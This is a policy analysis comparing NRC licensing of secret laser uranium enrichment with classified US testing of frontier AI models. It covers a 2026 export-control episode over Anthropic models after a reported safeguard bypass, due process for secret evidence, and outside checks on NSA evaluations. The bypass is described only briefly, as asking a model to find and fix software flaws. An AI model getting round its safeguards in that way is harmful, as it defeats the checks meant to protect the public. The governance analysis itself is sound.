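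The 1999 assessment was also a weak substitute. It supported a decision to transfer the technology between two friendly countries, ten years before GLE applied to build a commercial plant. If an American company had invented the process in the United States, there would have been no agreement to assess. For domestic inventions, the NRC relied on the Energy Department to classify the technology and on the secrecy rules to contain it.

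A weapons programme needs far less enriched uranium than the power industry, so a country could build a much smaller plant than GLE's. One commenter noted that even an inefficient pilot plant could be a serious risk.

The third argument exposed the main gap in the NRC's review, because guards and safes can protect a design but can't hide the fact that a commercial plant works. The NRC answered that whether a licence might show a technology to be feasible "is not a consideration" in its decisions. It regarded such questions as national policy for the President and Congress to decide. That is a defensible view of a regulator's job, but it meant that the NRC could examine all the classified material on the plant's safety and security without weighing the risk that most worried the physicists.

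Other experts disagreed about the size of that risk. Christopher White, a GE-Hitachi spokesman, told WHQR that countries seeking weapons were using simpler processes and had little reason to copy SILEX. Arjun Makhijani of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research replied that the centrifuges behind Pakistan's arsenal came from European blueprints. His example is a warning about theft, which the NRC's rules address, but it also shows that such rules can fail and that a country will go to a lot of trouble to get a technology it knows works.

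The timing made the refusal look worse. The petition had been pending for 22 months when the NRC licensed the plant. A month later, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*, the staff recommended rejecting it, and the commissioners agreed in May 2013. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, had asked in August 2012 for an assessment before any decision, but the reply from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2012) is dated a week after the licence.

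Francis Slakey, who had filed the petition, called the decision "unfortunate" in the American Physical Society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013). He said the change would have had an immediate benefit by making proliferation harder. The commissioners made one small concession by telling their staff to check periodically that the rules were strong enough for the proliferation challenges of technologies new to the NRC (Bavol, *Staff Requirements*, 2013).

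GLE never built the Wilmington plant, so nobody found out whether a working one would have encouraged imitators.

### Paducah

The Paducah plant could provide that test. It would enrich depleted uranium left over from a closed government plant next door. The licence lets GLE enrich uranium up to 8% uranium-235, far below the level used in weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*. GLE hopes to start production by the end of 2030 but hasn't made a final decision on whether to invest.

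The NRC reviewed this application in less than half the time it had spent on Wilmington. GLE said the review finished two months early, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). Experience with the earlier application presumably helped, but the period between the final reviews and the licence was also shorter. It lasted seven months in 2012, whereas in 2026 the final environmental statement came out in late October, which left about five weeks for any hearing on the finished reviews.

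The campaign group TMIA says on its web page *Update on Paducah Enrichment* that two parties asked for a hearing. It criticises the NRC for relying on an environmental study written for reactors, and questions whether the Energy Department may legally sell the depleted uranium. The environmental group Kentucky Resources Council and several residents sued over the environmental review, but WKMS reports that their case was dismissed. As in New Mexico, these disputes were mostly about things that people without clearances could study. The laser process was still secret, and GLE still didn't have to submit a proliferation assessment.

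### How far the comparison with AI holds

An enrichment plant's design can change after licensing, so the comparison with AI models, which can change within weeks, is closer than it might seem. In September 2011, Louisiana Energy Services asked to add a new type of centrifuge to its safety documents, and the NRC agreed eight months later. That was the 54th amendment to a licence less than six years old, or about one every 40 days, though many were presumably minor.

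The bigger difference is that the effects of changing a model are harder to predict. Engineers can usually calculate how a new centrifuge will affect a plant's safety, but evaluators have to retest a model after another month of training because nobody can reliably calculate how that training will affect its knowledge of weapons.

The hazards of enrichment are also familiar. Apart from the lasers, the main dangers at Wilmington were toxic gas and accidental chain reactions. The NRC staff could use handbooks on both that were more than ten years old. AI evaluators have no handbook for judging which scores on a weapons test indicate that a model is dangerous.

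This uncertainty makes the burden of proof more important for AI than for enrichment, which regulators understand better. A company that wants to enrich uranium has to show that its plant will be safe, and the NRC can refuse the licence if the evidence is inconclusive. US classified testing of AI is formally voluntary, so a developer can release a model even after an inconclusive test.

The NRC's timetable is too slow for frontier AI, since even the 17 months at Paducah would outlast most frontier models. An AI regulator would do better to approve a developer's testing and security procedures in advance, then check each model against them. The NRC oversees classified information in a similar way, by approving each enrichment company's security plan and inspecting the company every year.

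The Energy Department takes part in those inspections and approves the companies' classified computer networks on the NRC's behalf, and the NRC pays for the help. CAISI could borrow weapons designers from NNSA on similar terms and keep responsibility for the result.

Enrichment companies also volunteered to follow extra security measures written by their trade association, and the NRC made compliance a condition of each licence. An agency could already write AI developers' many voluntary promises into its testing agreements, but only with companies willing to sign.

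| NRC practice | What it could mean for AI | Does it need a law? |
|---|---|---|
| List of evidence, with the classification of each item | List of tests, with dates, model versions and classification levels | No |
| Public and restricted versions of one safety report | Evaluators write both versions of their findings | No |
| Formal procedure for staff to disagree | Evaluators can record a dissent, with an unclassified notice that it exists | No |
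| Help from another agency's specialists | NNSA or NSA staff work on a civilian evaluation | No, if the agencies agree |
| Review by independent judges with clearances | A cleared panel checks the evaluators' reasoning | Only if its decisions are binding |
| Duty to apply and prove safety | Developers must submit models and evidence before release | Yes |
| Power to refuse | A regulator can block or delay a release | Yes |
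| Right to request a hearing and go to court | Affected people can challenge a release | Yes |

The government could start on the first four immediately, at little cost, and outsiders would learn far more than they know now. A list of tests might reveal which dangers the government is studying, but broad headings such as "nuclear" and "cyber" would reveal little. However, a president could cancel these practices immediately, as Trump did with NSM-25, so even these would be more secure if written into law.

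The last three need an act of Congress, because an executive order alone couldn't create a system like the NRC's. A new statute should also avoid the NRC's gap over proliferation. The NSA's cyber test already has a similar gap, because a model could pass it and still give dangerous help with biology. Releasing a powerful model can also show rival developers what is possible, just as a working laser plant might. If Congress has one agency decide on releases and another judge these wider risks, it should require the second to submit a written assessment before the first decides.

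## Contesting and checking a secret finding

A company that disagrees with the NRC's staff about an enrichment plant can argue its case before independent judges. Anthropic had no hearing and no set procedure for an appeal in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and the company took both offline worldwide. Anthropic thought officials had misjudged the danger, and it negotiated with them instead. Its technical staff met officials almost every day at first, according to Reuters reporting carried by teiss. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

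### What officials told Anthropic

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

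Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, which they didn't describe. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, which is based on a copy of the letter.

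| Who | What they are known to have received |
|---|---|
| White House and Commerce Department | Amazon's report and calls from other companies |
| Anthropic | A spoken account of the bypass, a letter without reasons, and a report it believed was the basis for the letter |
| Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert | Amazon's report, from Anthropic |
| Congress | An official's testimony in July |
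| The public | Anthropic's posts, leaks to the press and some of the letter's wording |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other models could do the same. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, blamed the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

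The bypass may not have been the only reason. According to a Washington Post report cited by Gizmodo, Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to an organisation that the White House considered too close to China, then withdrawn the access. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that an early version of this story had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If the story is true, Anthropic's rebuttals in the first days addressed only part of the case against it.

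### Did a classified evaluation play a part?

No public evidence shows that a classified evaluation informed Lutnick's letter. The NSA's classified benchmark wasn't due until August, and less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which is too short for a careful test.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI works with cleared evaluators, so he may have meant a classified assessment. But Anthropic says CAISI thought Fable's original safeguards were extremely strong. If so, CAISI is unlikely to have raised the alarm about the bypass.

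The earlier test of Mythos on classified government systems is a more plausible influence on the directive. Senator Warner described the test in alarming terms on 11 June, the day before the directive. An official then said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. That condition makes sense if officials had just learned how vulnerable those systems were. But AP covered both events without linking them, so the connection is a guess.

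### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

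Outsiders can judge OpenAI's case even less well than Anthropic's. Anthropic could publish its understanding of the bypass and test other models against it. OpenAI described no dangerous finding about GPT-5.6 in its announcement, from a classified test or otherwise. Officials may have just wanted time to look at the model, which would be a reasonable request but not a finding that anyone could contest.

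### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government sets secret standards, decides who may use a model early and tells companies when they may release it. The group accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

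Transformer agrees that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this "the worst version" of it. Commerce acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and during a feud with the company. Hoefer worries that each private decision becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on.

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, so "without a statute" is not quite accurate. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* why it is doubtful that these powers cover a chatbot. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of the department's published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, indicate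 that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

The bill is the weakest of these points, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim. Mayer Brown also accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

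The government says that testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and that export controls are a separate power, which it used because of a real risk. Kessler said a letter of this kind doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. He also rejected the idea that more regulation means more security. Yet he told the committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

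That remark supports the critics better than any of their own arguments. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already complained that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order, a strange complaint to make about a voluntary scheme. Another official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The scheme was therefore licensing in practice for the most capable models, but not for weaker ones, since the same official said they posed no comparable threat.

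### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

The leading case on how a business can answer secret evidence about it involved Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012, Ralls bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected on national security grounds. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the government did not show the company the evidence.

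In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated Ralls's constitutional right to due process. Before losing its property, Ralls was entitled to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence, but it had no right to the classified evidence. The judges also said they could review whether the procedure was fair, but not the president's view of the danger. The case went back to a lower court, and the parties settled in 2015.

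Ralls would have helped Anthropic in June. Amazon's report was apparently unclassified, since Anthropic could give it to an outside expert. The ruling would have required officials to give Anthropic the report and consider the company's reply, including its tests of weaker models. In an emergency, officials could probably have restricted the models first and heard from the company afterwards.

Anthropic would still have faced two obstacles in court. First, it would have had to show that the government had deprived it of something the Constitution protects. Courts have long held that nobody has a right to export, so the government would argue that the letter took nothing away. Anthropic could reply that the letter had in practice stopped its American sales as well. Second, Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use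 to challenge federal agencies. A developer would therefore have to rely on the Constitution or argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, made the second argument when it asked a court to cancel the directive. The government may argue that the case became moot once it lifted the controls.

Ralls would help the developer much less if the evidence were an NSA test result instead of Amazon's report. The developer could see any unclassified material in the file, but not the result. A developer that objected only to the "covered" label would have an even weaker case, because the label imposes no duty and so arguably deprives the company of nothing.

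### Summaries, cleared lawyers and judges reading alone

A developer would then need one of three other methods, the most useful of which is an unclassified substitute. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary or an admitted fact, if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. The Act would protect a developer only in a criminal case, such as a prosecution for breaking the export controls.

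Civil cases have no equivalent statute, but a ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, comes close. Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, partly on classified evidence. In 2011 the court held that Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the evidence. It left the freeze in place because it thought neither step would have changed the result. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so they could sue in a court that must follow this precedent.

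A cleared lawyer could read the NSA's finding only if the government agreed to show it to her, since judges are reluctant to order access. She couldn't discuss it with her client's engineers, which is a serious problem when the dispute is technical. She might not notice, for example, that the testers had used an outdated version of the model, and the engineers who would notice couldn't read the report. She would need a cleared expert from outside the company, and few exist.

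The government usually prefers to show secret evidence to the judge alone. It did this when TikTok challenged the law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on the secret material, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased the Court had not considered evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see.

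A judge who reviews a secret file alone can check whether it contains any evidence, but she hears only the government's account of it. Anthropic's best argument in June was that older models could find the same flaws. If the NSA's file left out that comparison, a judge might not think to ask for it. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a civil case altogether and sometimes ends the case.

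A developer challenging a restriction based on a classified test would most likely see the unclassified part of the file and perhaps a short summary of the rest, which the judge would read in full. Congress or the NSA could improve on this by requiring an unclassified statement of the secret evidence, as the NRC does.

### The NSA's combined roles

Courts can do little about a bad test, so its quality depends on checks made before anyone sues. Those checks are especially important because the NSA's director sets the threshold, or at least applies it, while his agency also breaks into foreign networks. The current director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations.

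These roles could affect the NSA's judgement. If a company takes part in the voluntary scheme, the "covered" label gives the government up to 30 days with its unreleased model. An agency that wants early access to good hacking tools therefore has a reason to set the threshold low. It also has a reason to keep secret any flaw the model finds that would help it spy.

The NSA has faced a similar suspicion before. In 2013, news reports based on leaked documents suggested that it had deliberately put a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as an encryption standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. NIST was formally responsible for that standard, whereas under Executive Order 14409 it is only consulted on the design of the test.

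There is a good argument for letting the NSA both attack networks and test AI models. People who attack networks for a living know which abilities are dangerous, and a tester without that experience might set easy or irrelevant tasks. Taking the test away from the NSA would probably make it worse, so the better remedy is to have someone outside the agency check its work.

### Research centres as outside assessors

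The Federation of American Scientists proposed such a check on 9 October 2026. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation of frontier models. These centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The four proposed candidates are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

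Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The arrangement would follow FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service before officials decide whether to authorise it. In a separate reform, NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access.

The centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict work for other clients, so unlike ordinary commercial auditors paid by the developer, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

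But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be a poor choice to assess the NSA's work. The others would be better, though they might still hesitate to embarrass an important part of their main customer.

The federation admits that another assessor would need extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It is probably right about the money, but there is less time to spare. If a centre needed ten days to repeat the most important tests, it would use a third of the 30-day window. The NSA could avoid most of this delay by letting the centre review the tasks and scoring before any model arrived, so that the centre only had to check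 a sample of the results during the window.

Each new assessor would also have to hold the secret tasks, which would increase the risk of a leak. Using one centre would limit that risk, but a second would make it easier to notice if the first had become too close to the NSA.

### Would the White House accord's auditors see classified results?

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to use outside auditors. President Trump and the companies' leaders signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

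Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls on its models
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the others' reports

The accord's external auditor would assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The clauses it quotes don't mention clearances or classified results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

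These commitments therefore give the auditors no access to classified results. The government could give an audit firm clearances and show it the findings, but the published commitments do not require it to.

Also, the auditors check whether the developer's safeguards work, not whether the government's test was sound. They could still use an unclassified finding. For example, if NNSA told a company to watch for certain signs of weapons work, an auditor could check that the company's classifier screened for them.

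### Inspectors general and the nuclear safety board

Several kinds of outside body could check a classified evaluation, and they differ most in who chooses them and how much they can publish.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Access to classified results | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer | Only with clearances and the agency's consent | What the developer agrees to publish |
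| Federally funded research centre | The Defense Department | Yes, for assigned work | What its sponsor allows |
| NSA's inspector general | The president, with the Senate's approval | Yes | Unclassified versions of some reports |
| A board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's approval | Yes | Unclassified recommendations and the agency's replies |

The NSA already has an inspector general, whose office could immediately start checking whether the agency applied the same threshold to every company, followed its own rules and kept a model's weights only as long as it had promised. She could report the details to Congress and publish a short version. Her auditors are less able to judge whether the tasks measure hacking ability, so she would have to borrow specialists.

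Inspectors general also have limited protection. The defense secretary can stop some investigations by the department's inspector general for national security reasons, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model for checking the science. Congress created it in 1988 because the Energy Department was judging the safety of its own weapons plants, much as the NSA now judges its own test. The Board has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Its technical staff can visit the plants and read classified documents.

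The Board can't shut down a plant or fine anyone. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject each one in writing. Both the recommendation and the reply are public, apart from any classified parts. In 2019, for example, the Board published a recommendation about accident risks at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Readers could learn that the Board considered some safety controls inadequate without learning how the weapons work.

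A similar board for AI could read the NSA's tasks and results, then publish a finding such as "the benchmark gives each model too few attempts" without revealing any task or software flaw. The NSA would have to answer in public, and a developer could cite the finding when challenging a restriction. The board could also cover NNSA's nuclear-risk tests of AI models, which the NSA's inspector general can't examine.

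In 2018, the Energy Department issued an order that limited the nuclear board's access to information and staff. The Board objected, and Congress then strengthened its legal right of access. The Board also needs three members for a quorum, so a president who dislikes its advice can weaken it by leaving seats empty. Its timetable suits buildings that last for decades, so a board for AI would do better to review the test itself once or twice a year and let a research centre that could finish within the 30 days check individual models.
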